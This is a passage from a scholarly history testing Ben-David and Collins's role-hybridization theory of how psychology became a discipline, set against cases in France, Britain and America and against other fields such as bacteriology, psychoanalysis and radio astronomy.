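The laboratory's first director, Henry Beaunis, is the French case closest to Wundt's. He had been an army doctor and taught in the medical faculty at Strasbourg. When Germany annexed the city in 1871, the faculty moved to Nancy, and Beaunis became its professor of physiology. He published on reaction times and hypnosis. In the preface to *Le somnambulisme provoqué*, his 1886 book on hypnosis, he said that he wanted to show that experiments could solve problems of "pure" psychology. He added that people might have thought the attempt absurd a few years earlier.

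Historians give two accounts of the laboratory's founding. According to Seguí (2019), the Collège de France created a laboratory connected with Ribot's chair, and Ribot, who had no experimental training, offered it to Beaunis. Nicolas and Murray say instead that Ribot could have asked for a laboratory but did not want one, and that Beaunis approached him in May or June 1888 for help persuading the ministry. Beaunis argued that France had no psychological laboratory and risked falling behind Germany and the United States.

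The second version is more convincing because it gives dates and agrees with Université Paris Cité's *History & Exhibitions*, according to which the laboratory belonged to the École Pratique and occupied rooms in the Sorbonne only because the ministry asked for them. The difference matters for the theory because, in this version, a physiologist set out on his own initiative to found a psychological laboratory.

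Beaunis fits the definition of a role hybrid better than any of the German founders except Wundt. He took a physiologist's methods into the study of the mind, and others filled his position after him. But neither the competition condition nor the status condition explains his move. He already had a chair of physiology, so a shortage of posts was not forcing him to leave the field. He did not enter philosophy, so he had no new colleagues whose low standing might make him keep his old methods. He may also have kept his old position for a time, since the proceedings of the *Congrès international de psychologie physiologique*, held in Paris in August 1889, still list him as a professor at Nancy seven months after his appointment to the laboratory.

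Ben-David and Collins could reply that their theory is about young men looking for a career, whereas Beaunis was fifty-eight and handed over to Binet after about five years. That is a fair reply, and his age and short tenure may explain why he founded no large school. But his case also means that a physiologist could create a hybrid position out of interest, with the help of a ministry worried about Germany. Wundt, too, had been interested in psychology long before his career stalled.

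Beaunis's position also passed to a succession of directors well into the twentieth century, but for decades it remained a single post in one building. A discipline may need a role that others can enter in order to grow, but such a role evidently isn't enough.

Charles Richet, a professor of physiology in the Paris medical faculty, behaved more as the theory implies. Evrard, Gumpper and colleagues credit him with a leading part, from 1875, in making hypnosis a respectable subject and giving psychology an institutional basis in France. He did this as a physiologist, and won a Nobel Prize in 1913 for work in physiology.

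### The hospital and the Church

Medicine influenced French psychology more than philosophy or physiology did. Ribot regarded illness as an experiment performed by nature, which could reveal how the mind normally works by showing how it breaks down. In progressive memory loss, for example, he found that people lose recent memories first and old habits last. Psychologists who worked this way needed patients more than timing instruments.

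Jean-Martin Charcot, the neurologist who ran the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, was an eager ally of Ribot. He chose which of his students should write for Ribot's journal and made sure they delivered on time. He also became president of the psychological society that Ribot helped found in 1885. Three of the five officers who organised the 1889 congress were medical men.

Ribot advised his students to take doctorates in both philosophy and medicine. Nicolas and Murray note that few managed it, because both degrees were demanding. Janet and Dumas earned both, and each set up a laboratory in a Paris hospital. The length of this training is a simple explanation for the small number of successors, and it doesn't involve amateurs.

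It also raises a doubt about how Ben-David and Collins measured failure. They left out anyone with a settled identity as a psychiatrist or physiologist. This exclusion suits a country where psychologists came from laboratories and philosophy seminars, but in France Janet and Dumas were creating a different hybrid role, the philosopher with a medical degree who studied patients. A historian looking for that role would find that it began in France and that others there later took it up.

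The evidence that religion held psychology back comes largely from Ribot's letters, and he had a personal grievance. As a young teacher he complained that the school chaplain had preached against him. During the contest of 1888 he wrote that a "fierce clerical" in the Academy had urged members to cast blank ballots rather than give him even second place, and sixteen did so. Many of his opponents feared that the new psychology would bring materialism into state teaching.

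Paul Janet, the leading spiritualist at the Sorbonne, voted for Ribot, although he had once berated him for half an hour over his attack on the old psychology. Janet then defended the new chair in print, pointing out that none of the leading German psychologists was a materialist. Ribot's opponents lost in 1885 and again in 1888. Religious and philosophical hostility probably delayed his appointment, but it does not explain well why so few posts followed once the government supported him.

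### Cambridge, Oxford and the British amateurs

Several British writers on the mind match the picture of the amateur. Galton, who had inherited money, measured the eyesight, hearing and strength of thousands of visitors to a London exhibition in 1884 and charged them threepence each. James Sully lived largely by his writing until he became a professor at University College London in 1892. Alexander Bain, however, was professor of logic at Aberdeen for twenty years, wrote the standard textbooks on the association of ideas and founded the journal *Mind* in 1876. He had students but no laboratory, so his successor was another professor of logic.

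The philosopher James Ward came closer to founding a school. He had prepared for the ministry, heard Lotze lecture at Göttingen and done research in physiology. In 1877, two years before Wundt's students began their experiments, Ward and the logician John Venn asked Cambridge for a laboratory of psychophysics, and the university refused. According to a story historians often repeat, an opponent said the laboratory would insult religion by putting the human soul in a pair of scales.

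The usual version of the story is second-hand, and one man's remark would not prove why a university voted as it did. Parliament had abolished most religious tests for Oxford and Cambridge posts in 1871, and any new laboratory was expensive. Later events suggest that money and the lack of a suitable department mattered more. Ward obtained a small grant for apparatus in 1891. Two years later the professor of physiology, Michael Foster, brought in the physician W. H. R. Rivers to lecture on the senses, and in 1897 Rivers had a room for experiments. His student Charles Myers, who had also trained in medicine, raised the money for a proper laboratory, much of it from his family and friends. The laboratory opened in 1913. Cambridge appointed its first professor of experimental psychology, Frederic Bartlett, in 1931.

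The role-hybridization theory fits Britain fairly well. Ward, a philosopher, could not get his laboratory, and experimental psychology developed alongside physiology, among men who did not need a chair of philosophy. It was an uncertain career, though. Rivers turned increasingly to anthropology, and Myers left Cambridge in 1922 to work in industrial psychology.

Oxford resisted longer. In 1898 the engineer Henry Wilde paid for a readership in mental philosophy, but he did not want its holder to do experiments. William McDougall, a medical graduate who held it from 1904, did them anyway, in rooms that the professor of physiology lent him. Oxford had no institute of experimental psychology until 1936 and no chair until after the Second World War.

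College teaching probably explains more of this than religion does. Most Oxford philosophers were college tutors who prepared undergraduates for examinations on Plato, Aristotle and later philosophers. A tutor who spent his time measuring reaction times would have neglected the work his college paid him to do. Prussia required future teachers to know some psychology, so the professors who examined them had an official reason to teach it.

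In 1919 Manchester appointed T. H. Pear to what many histories call Britain's first full-time chair of psychology. University of Nottingham's *A little bit of history* dates the appointment of the first woman to hold a British chair, Beatrice Edgell of the University of London, to 1927. Histories usually put the number of British chairs in 1939 at about half a dozen. That is low, but Germany had only six separate chairs of psychology in 1931. Germany's advantage was that psychologists also held chairs of philosophy.

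Counting professorships may be the wrong way to study Britain. *The emergence of psychology*, a book chapter on how the subject separated from philosophy, finds that the usual signs of a new discipline (professorships, journals and societies) do not fit the British case. British psychologists founded a society in 1901 and a journal in 1904, well before any of them had a full-time professorship of psychology. Ben-David and Collins could reasonably answer that these people were interested in psychology but had no career in it, and that growth was slow until the posts appeared. Some who did get posts had learned their methods in Germany. Edgell took her doctorate at Würzburg, and Charles Spearman, who built up psychology at University College London, took his at Leipzig.

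### Do two failures confirm the theory?

In a 1972 article on the German university and experimental psychology, Velma Dobson and Darryl Bruce proposed a different explanation, stressing the German professor's freedom to teach what he chose. Wundt could lecture on psychology from a chair of philosophy without anyone's permission, while Oxford tutors and French lycée teachers had to follow an examination syllabus.

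Freedom to teach does not by itself produce a laboratory, however. Ribot had as much freedom at the Collège de France as Wundt had at Leipzig, and he used it to lecture on the emotions. German professors had been free to teach as they liked for decades before 1879. But freedom explains how a single appointment could change a subject, because once Wundt had his chair, no examining board could make him teach like his predecessor. Greenwood gives linguistics as another new subject that the German system made room for, which suggests that the advantage was not peculiar to psychology.

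The small number of psychology posts in France and Britain cannot explain why they took other paths, because Germany had none in 1870. The theory concerns posts in philosophy and physiology. France had many philosophy posts but closed them to physiologists, while Britain had few posts in either field. Both countries lacked so many of the theory's conditions that comparing them with Germany cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

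A simpler hypothesis fits all three countries equally well. A new subject can take hold where an outsider can win an existing chair and then decide freely what to do with it. Germany allowed both. France kept outsiders out of its philosophy chairs, and Oxford and Cambridge tied most philosophers to college teaching. This hypothesis doesn't require blocked careers in physiology or a gap in standing between physiology and philosophy. Ben-David and Collins also tried to explain why a physiologist would leave his field, but the one French physiologist who clearly did so already had a chair.

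## The American route: new posts and separation from philosophy

In 1870 the United States seemed no more likely than France or Britain to produce a new profession of psychologists. It had no psychological laboratory and few posts in physiology, and most of its philosophy teachers were clergymen. By 1904 it had forty-nine laboratories, and psychology ranked fourth among the sciences in number of doctorates, according to Greenwood's *Psychology in America* (2015).

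Ben-David and Collins attributed this growth to Americans importing the role of psychologist, which Germans had already created. Young Americans trained in Germany, came home as psychologists and found universities that were hiring. The American case is therefore a good test of whether a science grows once people can make a career of it, but it cannot show why the role first appeared.

### Philosophy in the old colleges

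Before the Civil War, American colleges usually ended their course of study with moral philosophy. *Philosophy in 19th C* (2025) traces the pattern to John Witherspoon, an eighteenth-century president of the college at Princeton, whose lectures were published in 1800. The colleges taught Scottish Common Sense philosophy, which held that the Creator had given people a moral sense to guide them. This philosophy remained the standard doctrine until the 1860s, and in some places long afterwards.

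Psychology was part of this course. Buchner's 1903 survey, *A Quarter Century of Psychology in America*, describes the typical textbook writer as a theologian who was his college's president and preacher as well as its professor of mental and moral philosophy. In 1879 G. Stanley Hall counted nearly 300 non-Catholic colleges, of which more than 200 were strictly denominational. He thought fewer than half a dozen taught metaphysics without reference to theology. Hall was looking for an academic post at the time and had reason to portray the existing teachers unfavourably, but Buchner's account agrees with his.

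Hall also complained that trustees' convictions determined what a professor of philosophy could teach. A physiologist therefore had little chance of taking over an existing chair and using it for experimental work, as Wundt did at Leipzig. He needed a university that would create a post for him, and such universities appeared after the Civil War. Johns Hopkins opened in Baltimore in 1876 with an emphasis on research, and Clark and Chicago followed within twenty years.

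### James, Hall and Cattell

Among Americans, William James had the career most like Wundt's. He held a medical degree, taught physiology at Harvard in the 1870s and moved into philosophy around 1880. In the mid-1870s he set up a room with instruments for class demonstrations, a few years before Wundt's students began their experiments. *Introduction to Section I* (Green, 2000), from an edition of early documents on psychological laboratories, dates the room to 1874, but James remembered 1875 or 1876.

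James's career in physiology was not blocked, however. Harvard had hired him to teach the subject and promoted him within a few years, and he moved to philosophy there because its questions interested him more. An American could evidently reach the study of the mind from physiology without German help. But James had little patience for laboratory work, and in the early 1890s he brought Hugo Münsterberg, a former student of Wundt's, from Freiburg to run a research laboratory at Harvard.

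Hall's early career was much less secure. He studied theology, took a doctorate under James in 1878, and then worked in Wundt's laboratory. In his autobiography he recalled concluding that neither psychology nor philosophy would earn him a living, and that he should study how to apply psychology to education. His public lectures on teaching helped him get a post at Johns Hopkins, where he opened a laboratory in 1883 and became professor of psychology and pedagogy. Hall did have trouble finding work, but in philosophy rather than physiology, and he entered the new field through the demand for trained teachers.

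Garvey's *List of American Psychology Laboratories* (1929), which draws on a questionnaire to about 200 institutions, records that the Johns Hopkins laboratory closed in 1887 and did not reopen until 1903. Hall left in 1888 to become the first president of Clark University. By the standard of Ben-David and Collins, the first American laboratory had trained students but had not yet secured a position that one of them could take over.

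James McKeen Cattell, who had worked at Leipzig in the mid-1880s, took up a professorship at the University of Pennsylvania in 1888. Buchner identifies it as the first in America for psychology alone. The post came with a laboratory and had no equivalent in Germany.

### From one laboratory to forty-nine

The number of laboratories rose quickly after 1888. The table combines counts by Buchner, Kusch, Greenwood and Garvey with membership figures for the American Psychological Association, which Hall founded in 1892.

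| Year | Psychological laboratories | Members of the Association |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | 1 | – |
| 1892 | 15 | 42 |
| 1894 | 25 | – |
| 1900 | 43 | 127 |
| 1904 | 49 | 169 |
| 1929–30 | more than 100 | 530, with 571 associates |

The totals are approximate, because some of these laboratories were rooms for class demonstrations and others were research institutes. Garvey's list has about forty for 1900, including one in an asylum. The last count also includes a few Canadian laboratories. The membership figures for 1930 come from Fernberger's *The American Psychological Association* (1932). Even with these uncertainties, American psychologists had far more laboratories than the Germans within two decades of Wundt's first experiments.

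Kusch reports, from work by Bringmann and Ungerer, that Wundt's students founded twelve of the forty-three laboratories that existed in 1900. Cattell set up laboratories at both Pennsylvania and Columbia, and Frank Angell did so at both Cornell and Stanford. Many founders of the other thirty-one had trained in America. Joseph Jastrow at Wisconsin and Edmund Sanford at Clark had been Hall's students, and Mary Calkins at Wellesley had been James's. Americans were therefore training their own experimental psychologists within a few years of importing the role.

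Contemporaries argued about these lines of descent. In 1895 Hall claimed in print to have supervised the founders of almost all the American laboratories, and James, Cattell, James Mark Baldwin and George Trumbull Ladd each published an objection. Ben-David and Collins relied on academic descent as their best evidence, and the dispute shows that founders had an interest in claiming pupils. But it was about who had taught whom in America, and none of the participants denied the debt to Germany.

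Laboratories also multiplied because professors moved. When Baldwin left Toronto for Princeton in 1893, he founded a laboratory there. August Kirschmann, whom Toronto had just hired from Leipzig as Baldwin's assistant, kept the Toronto laboratory going for fifteen years. In 1903 Baldwin reopened the laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Such moves look like examples of the competition among universities that Ben-David described in 1971.

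Krohn's 1894 survey for the federal government, *Facilities in Experimental Psychology in the Colleges of the United States*, gathered descriptions of laboratories from the universities that ran them. Laboratories helped universities show that they were modern, and Green remarks that the entries for the richer laboratories often read like advertisements to prospective students.

Setting up a psychology laboratory was not especially expensive. Wisconsin's first grant for its laboratory, in 1888, was 500 dollars, and Iowa's two years later was 175. At about 4.2 marks to the dollar, Iowa's grant was worth about 735 marks, within the 600 to 900 marks a year that Leipzig received at first. Wisconsin's was worth 2,100 marks, a little more than Leipzig's annual allowance in 1909. The American grants were single payments, while Leipzig's funding was annual, so a typical American laboratory was probably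 no richer than Wundt's. The Americans' advantage was the number of universities willing to pay for a laboratory and a professor to run it.

### Did the posts come before the research?

The early history of American journals offers some support for the idea that a new profession can precede and cause growth in research. Hall founded the *American Journal of Psychology* in 1887 to publish scientific rather than speculative work, but Green (2000), in *Introduction to Section II*, finds that Hall had trouble filling it with experiments. The main article in the fourth issue was a study of more than 130 pages on the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and the eighth issue had a piece on symbolic logic. By the mid-1890s one journal could no longer hold all the experimental work. Cattell and Baldwin founded the *Psychological Review* in 1894, when there were about twenty-five laboratories.

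The theory predicts this sequence, although Hall's editing may have exaggerated the early shortage. He ran the journal mainly for his own circle at Johns Hopkins and Clark and published little or nothing by several leading psychologists, including Cattell and Baldwin, so some of the missing experiments may have existed elsewhere. Even so, only a handful of laboratories existed in 1887, and most of the work in the journals of the 1890s could not have been done before those laboratories opened.

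The conclusion applies more to quantity than to quality. In the early 1890s, American laboratories already outnumbered German ones but had produced few experiments that changed the field. According to Greenwood, Americans overtook Germans in research publications in 1913.

### One association, then several

Hall's association included other scholars as well as experimenters. Green (2001), in *Introduction to Section III*, lists the twenty-six scholars who accepted Hall's invitation in 1892. They included two psychiatrists, two specialists in education and several philosophers, among them John Dewey and Josiah Royce. By Green's classification, four of the association's first ten presidents were philosophers.

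Some members of the American Psychological Association wanted the philosophers to meet separately. In 1896 Lightner Witmer, who directed the Pennsylvania laboratory, moved that the annual meeting accept only papers on psychological subjects, and asked for a plan for a separate philosophical association. An anonymous editorialist that year regretted that the rules of the meetings favored the philosophers and that experimenters were withdrawing. By 1899 the programme had an experimental section and a philosophical one. Other members thought the experimenters needed philosophers. At the first annual meeting Münsterberg described his fellow experimenters as "rich in decimals but poor in ideas".

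Philosophers in the Midwest founded the Western Philosophical Association at the start of 1900. The American Philosophical Association followed in 1901, according to Toulmin and Leary, and first met in the spring of 1902. Historians disagree about why the philosophers separated from the psychologists. John O'Donnell and other historians of psychology say that experimenters had built the American Psychological Association in opposition to the old philosophical psychology and eventually pushed the philosophers out. Daniel Wilson, a historian of American philosophy, argued in 1990 that prominent members on both sides had tried to keep the subjects together, and that the philosophers ended an intolerable situation themselves by forming their own society.

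Membership lists support Wilson's account, but they also suggest a milder break than either account describes. Of the 98 founding members of the American Philosophical Association, 62 already belonged to the psychologists' association, including Hall, Cattell and Edward Thorndike, who were not abandoning experimental work. Few philosophers left the psychologists' association, and its membership rose from 127 in 1900 to 135 two years later. James at first refused to join the philosophers' association, writing that the philosopher is "a lone beast dwelling in his individual burrow", but he joined in 1904.

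Wilson also notes that many philosophers hoped to make their own field "scientific", by which they usually meant rigorous, informed about facts and in the hands of experts. Like the experimenters, they were distancing themselves from the clergymen who had taught the subject. A national association was a sign of a profession, so philosophers had reason to want one regardless of any conflict with psychologists.

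### How the departments separated

Most psychologists still shared a department with philosophers when these associations began, and the departments divided at very different times. According to Columbia University's *A Brief History*, a single department there taught moral and intellectual philosophy together with English literature in 1867. English separated in 1881, leaving a department of philosophy, ethics and psychology. Cattell took a post in psychology there about ten years later. At Clark, Hall tried from the start to keep psychology apart from philosophy. Chicago separated the two around 1904.

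Small colleges could not afford separate professors of philosophy and psychology. One man taught both subjects at James Millikin University in Illinois in the late 1920s, and Garvey's correspondent there said he had no time for a laboratory. The head of a joint department at the University of Manitoba, in Canada, expected nothing beyond undergraduate teaching until the university appointed "a real psychologist instead of a 'philosopher'". These replies support Ben-David and Collins, since both universities taught psychology but the shared post left nobody free to do research in it.

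Harvard, one of the richest universities, divided its department only in the mid-1930s, so a lack of money cannot explain every delay. The philosophers and psychologists there had an unusually strong partnership. James had belonged to both groups, and Münsterberg argued that psychology should stay with philosophy. Toulmin and Leary (1985), in *The Cult of Empiricism in Psychology, and Beyond*, name Harvard as a notable exception because psychologists there had to fight for separation. Elsewhere, philosophers often took the lead in calling for it. Some complained of psychologism, as the Germans did, and had financial as well as intellectual motives.

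Toulmin and Leary do not spell out the financial motive, but it probably resembled the one behind the German petition of 1913. If a university divided a department and hired someone new, the philosophers kept their posts and no longer had to share them. The German petitioners wanted this from their ministries and mostly failed to get it. American philosophers rarely faced the same threat, because many American psychologists held new posts, whereas German psychologists had taken existing chairs of philosophy. The American dispute was therefore mostly about rooms, programmes and budgets, and universities could settle it by growing.

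Laboratory teaching gave psychologists a strong claim to a share of this growth. Sanford published a course of 169 experiments on sensation and perception between 1891 and 1893, and colleges across the country used it. Unlike a lecture on ethics, the course required apparatus, space and supervision for each student. Calkins reported from Wellesley in 1892 that some students had "detested" the experiments "from beginning to end". But compulsory drill made the laboratory part of undergraduate teaching, so a university could justify paying for one even if its professor made no discoveries.

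Schools also created demand for psychology. Hall founded a journal of education in 1891 and promoted the study of children, and teacher-training colleges began to offer psychology. In Prussia the same demand had left psychology with the philosophers, but American colleges were adding teachers anyway, so there it helped to create new posts. But Garvey was struck in 1929 by how many teacher-training colleges still had no laboratory, which suggests that schools paid more readily for psychologists' teaching than for their experiments.

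Applied work became more important as the first wave of founding slowed. Many American psychologists turned to newer specialties such as mental tests, advertising and industry, as Zloczower's account would predict. In 1898 Edward Titchener, the Englishman who ran the Cornell laboratory, wrote that "the places are filled" and predicted harder competition, but more than fifty new laboratories opened over the next three decades. Psychologists therefore probably took up applied work more for its own attractions than for lack of other openings. Toulmin and Leary stress that reformers and businessmen wanted results from psychologists. The army's intelligence testing in the First World War was also considered a great success, although some of the work was less valid than people believed.

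As psychologists looked more to schools and employers, they needed philosophers' approval less. In 1913, while Wundt was defending psychology's place in philosophy, the American John B. Watson called for a psychology that studied only behaviour and aimed to predict and control it. Toulmin and Leary note that philosophers had helped prepare the way for Watson's programme. Edgar Singer, for example, had anticipated its main emphases in 1911. The separation was therefore not simply a conflict between experimenters and philosophers. According to Green, the *Journal of Philosophy, Psychology, and Scientific Methods* had become the *Journal of Philosophy* by about 1920.

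### A borrowed role

The American founders do not fit the definition of role hybridization. Cattell learned to be a psychologist in an existing laboratory and then took a job as one, rather than moving from physiology to philosophy and bringing physiological methods with him. He therefore had no conflict between old colleagues and new to resolve. James did move between fields, but from a secure position, and he ended his career as a philosopher. Hall came from theology and philosophy and learned experimental methods late.

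This limits what the American success can prove, but it does not refute Ben-David and Collins, who used their conditions to explain the invention of the role and not its spread. The United States cannot count as a second case in which the competition and status conditions produced psychology, because competition played no visible part there. The status condition holds more clearly, since Green describes the growing prestige of science in American universities. But that prestige mainly influenced the people who founded and paid for posts, which is closer to Dorothy Ross's explanation of why a German candidate with a scientific specialty had an advantage.

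The Americans also changed the role they borrowed from Germany. Toulmin and Leary argue that most Americans took only the experimental part of Wundt's programme, in an altered form, and dropped the philosophy that accompanied it. The psychologist at Leipzig was a professor of philosophy who ran a laboratory, while his counterpart at Pennsylvania in 1888 was a professor of psychology.

By the mid-1880s the Germans had supplied the new role's tasks, standards and training, but German psychologists still made their careers as philosophers. The complete role arguably first existed in America. Ben-David and Collins could fairly answer that Americans could not have built careers in psychology until Germans had shown them how a psychologist worked. Their account would then need two stages, in which hybridization produced the new kind of work in Germany and new posts made it a profession in America.

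Ross gave more weight to individuals. Hilgard, Leary and McGuire (1991), in *The History of Psychology*, cite her among the critics who thought that explanations by the spirit of the age left too little room for individual initiative, and in 1972 she published a biography of Hall. His career shows how much one person could do. Within a decade he founded a laboratory, two journals and an association, and took charge of a university. He was in a position to act on the plea in his address *The Unity of Mental Science* for "yet more differentiation and specialization between men, departments, and institutions".

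Hall's energy explains a good deal about when American institutions appeared and who controlled them. It is less likely to explain why they lasted, because the laboratories and the association flourished long after his colleagues had rebelled against him. Greenwood's figures for sociology suggest a broader cause, which is that American universities were making room for many new subjects, including ones that owed nothing to a migration of physiologists. By 1910 American universities had about fifty full-time professors of sociology and around 400 colleges taught the subject, while France, where Émile Durkheim had introduced it, had only three chairs as late as 1930.

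## Role hybrids in other sciences

Ben-David first described role hybridization in a study of medicine, six years before he and Collins applied it to psychology. Other sociologists have since studied new fields in astronomy, the social sciences and modern research careers, sometimes to test the idea and sometimes to answer different questions. Their cases help to show whether the idea explains anything beyond the founding of psychology at Leipzig. The questions for each case are whether people changed posts, whether they did so because of scarce jobs or a difference in status, and whether they left behind a role that others could take over.

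### Pasteur and Freud

Ben-David's 1960 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, "Roles and Innovations in Medicine", examined the common belief that outsiders make the great medical discoveries. By the middle of the nineteenth century, research and medical practice were becoming separate occupations. Professors could choose problems that interested other professors, while practising doctors had pressing problems but little time or reward for research. Ben-David argued that bacteriology and psychoanalysis came from people who combined the two roles and applied the methods and standards of academic science to practitioners' problems. In the 1966 account, by contrast, the hybrid combined two university subjects.

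Louis Pasteur was a chemist known for his work on crystals. In 1854 he became professor and dean at Lille, a manufacturing city, where a maker of beetroot alcohol asked him why some of his vats were going bad. Pasteur treated this as a theoretical question about what fermentation is, and concluded that living microbes cause it. He went on to study diseases of wine, silkworms, cattle and people. Ben-David and Collins, who returned to the example in 1966, thought he founded a specialty because he kept his theoretical outlook when he moved to practical work.

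Pasteur remained a professor of chemistry for years after he took up fermentation. Competition for jobs cannot explain his change of subject, since he had won his first chair before he was thirty. Status is a more plausible explanation. University chemists ranked above brewers and vintners, and a chemist who wanted the Academy of Sciences to keep listening to him had good reason to keep his laboratory habits. But Pasteur might have kept those habits anyway, because they solved the problems he was working on.

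The Institut Pasteur, which opened in Paris in 1888, gave Pasteur's successors somewhere to work. From 1889 Émile Roux taught a course there in the techniques of microbiology, so young doctors could learn them without first becoming chemists. Pasteur died in 1895, but Hage and Mote (2010), in *Transformational Organizations and a Burst of Scientific Breakthroughs*, treat 1889 to 1919 as a single burst of discovery. They look for its cause in how the institute was organised, and think the usual explanation, complex teams whose members exchange ideas, is not enough. Their account fits Ben-David's argument, since an organisation can keep hiring after its founder has gone.

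Robert Koch, Pasteur's German rival, moved in the other direction, from medicine into science, and gained standing by it. He was a district medical officer in a small town in Prussian Poland when he worked out the life cycle of the anthrax bacillus in his home laboratory. He published the result in 1876, moved to the Imperial Health Office in Berlin in 1880, and became professor of hygiene there in 1885. By Ben-David and Collins's 1966 reasoning, someone who rises this way should take on the habits of his new colleagues and drop his old concerns. Koch did learn to work as a scientist, but he kept studying the diseases he had worked on as a medical officer.

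Sigmund Freud's early career fits the 1966 account better than Wundt's does. Freud spent about six years in the Vienna physiological institute of Ernst Brücke, a member of the Berlin circle that had sworn to explain organisms only by physical and chemical forces. Brücke's two assistants were only about ten years older than Freud, so he could expect a long wait for a paid post. In 1882 Brücke advised him to give up a career in research because Freud had no money. Freud trained at the general hospital, studied with Charcot in Paris and opened a private practice in 1886. Ben-David and Collins held that he tried to keep his standing as a scientist by turning medical practice into a form of research.

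Both conditions apply to Freud, since he left because he could not get a post and moved into an occupation that scientists respected less than their own. He also founded a role. By the 1920s a candidate could train as a psychoanalyst at an institute in Berlin, undergo analysis himself and then earn a living from patients. None of this required a university chair. Ben-David and Collins had made regular academic posts in both fields a condition for a hybrid role, but psychoanalysts could live on patients' fees instead of a salary.

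It is harder to identify the method Freud brought with him. He had learned to dissect and stain nerve tissue, but he used neither skill in psychoanalysis. He kept the physiologist's ambition to explain mental life by causes and the conviction that he was doing science. If an ambition counts as a method, the definition of a role hybrid becomes very loose, as it did when Kusch extended it to Brentano.

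### Ludwik Fleck, a hybrid without heirs

Explaining why some disciplines succeed requires comparing them with failures. *Ludwik Fleck's Roles in Society* (1988) applies Ben-David's model to one failure, although its purpose was to explain where Fleck's ideas came from. Fleck was a bacteriologist in the Polish city of Lwów who, for most of the interwar years, worked in hospital and private laboratories without a university chair. In 1935 he published a book on how doctors had arrived at the modern idea of syphilis and a blood test for it. He argued that a scientific fact takes shape within a "thought collective", a community whose members learn to see things the same way.

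According to this study, social conditions led Fleck, an outsider, to adopt a strategy of role hybridization, which then led him to combine ideas. Ben-David would have expected this order, in which a man's position changes before his thought does. The study considers Ben-David's approach better than that of the "strong programme", a school of sociologists in the 1970s who looked for the social causes of scientific beliefs, whether true or false. On this reading, Ben-David interprets a person's choices as sensible responses to his situation and does not treat his beliefs as effects of social causes, so the truth of the beliefs remains a separate matter.

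The interpretation protects Ben-David from the charge of relativism, but it conflicts with his and Collins's hope of finding conditions that would predict new disciplines. If the theory only explains a choice after it is made, it can't predict who will make it.

Fleck's book had few readers until the historian Thomas Kuhn mentioned it in 1962, and an English translation appeared only in 1979. After the Second World War Fleck became a professor of microbiology. Nobody ever employed him as a sociologist of science, so no student could succeed him as one. His ideas lay unused until people with suitable posts took them up, which is what Ben-David and Collins thought happens to ideas without an established academic role. By 1979 universities had begun to employ people to study science as a social activity, and they gave Fleck the following he had lacked.

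### Scientists who entered philosophy

Collins returned to the subject in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). The University of Pennsylvania's *Randall Collins, Ph.D* describes the book as an analysis of networks of philosophers and mathematicians in Asia and the West over more than two thousand years that looks for patterns associated with higher and lower creativity. Collins traced who taught whom, who knew whom and who argued with whom, much as he and Ben-David had done for the German psychologists.

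His main finding is that when philosophy is lively, about three to six rival schools usually share the attention of the philosophical community. If there are more, the extra schools lose their followers or merge with others. In a short essay reposted online in 2020, *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, he gives this limited attention as one reason intellectual quarrels are bitter. He also argues that the interests of a class or a religion shape ideas only indirectly, and that an idea matters to intellectuals when it is new in their own field of argument and changes their rivals' positions.

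This makes outsiders more important. A philosopher who repeats what his teachers said is unlikely to win one of the few places, whereas a mathematician who brings an unfamiliar technique has something distinctive to offer and an immediate dispute with those who cannot use it. Role hybridization becomes one of several ways in which networks cross and produce new positions, and it no longer has to produce a new discipline.

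Collins's modern examples include several people who argued over psychologism. Frege and Husserl came from mathematics, and Russell had studied it at Cambridge before he turned to philosophy. Moritz Schlick, who had criticised Husserl's argument from exactness, took his doctorate in physics under Max Planck. In 1922 Vienna appointed him to a chair of philosophy that the physicist Ernst Mach had once held, and he gathered the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who wanted philosophy to meet the standards of logic and physics. One member, Rudolf Carnap, had proposed a dissertation on the theory of space and time at Jena, but the professors of physics and philosophy each told him it belonged to the other's field.

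Several of these people did change posts. Mach gave up a chair of physics at Prague for one in Vienna that dealt with the history and theory of the sciences. A shortage of jobs cannot explain his move, since he had held the Prague chair for twenty-eight years. The status condition fits better, because physics had enormous prestige by the 1920s and the members of the Circle judged philosophical claims by its standards. Their work produced a recognisable specialist, the philosopher of science, who had his own journals but usually trained and worked in a department of philosophy.

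Collins's book has critics in the sociology of philosophy, a young field that tries to link philosophical thought to the social conditions it comes from (Lundberg 2014, *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*). Fuller complains in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy* (2000) that Collins keeps too close to the history that professional analytic philosophers tell about themselves. If he is right, Collins's sample has the same fault as the 1966 one, which was drawn from histories of psychology. Analytic philosophers regard Frege and Russell as their founders, so a network drawn from their histories will show mathematicians at its most creative points. A scientist who entered philosophy and made no impression on it would not appear in the network.

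### Radio and X-ray astronomy

Astronomy shows migration more clearly, because many physicists entered it recently enough for sociologists to interview them. In *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), David Edge, a former radio astronomer, and the sociologist Michael Mulkay studied how radio astronomy developed in Britain, mainly at Cambridge and at Jodrell Bank, the University of Manchester's observatory. They interviewed participants and analysed their publications.

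The founders of radio astronomy in Britain were physicists who had worked on radar during the Second World War. In 1945 Bernard Lovell took surplus army radar equipment to Jodrell Bank to look for traces of cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Most of the echoes he detected came from meteors. Martin Ryle returned from war work to the Cavendish Laboratory, the physics department at Cambridge, and began studying radio waves from the sun. Neither man applied for an astronomer's job. Their research moved from the upper atmosphere to the sun and then to distant galaxies, and by the time it had clearly become astronomy, they had large groups, their own telescopes and students.

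Competition for jobs played little part in this. British physics was expanding after the war, and Ryle and Lovell had secure posts in physics departments that supported them, so they had no need to defend their standing as physicists against astronomers. Edge and Mulkay found little of the hostility that the German psychologists met. Optical astronomers could help identify the radio sources, and the newcomers did not want the astronomers' chairs. Manchester created a professorship of radio astronomy for Lovell in 1951, and Cambridge created one for Ryle in 1959.

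The resulting role had many successors, and it arose without a blocked career or a conflict of roles. Mulkay explained the migration better in a 1975 article with Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar. They suggested that scientists move into a new area when results in their old one are losing importance, when they have run out of promising problems, when they have a technique that others could use, or when outside events have disrupted their research. The radar physicists had the technique, and the war had interrupted their earlier work. Only the shortage of problems resembles the competition condition, but it concerns research topics, which can run out while jobs remain plentiful.

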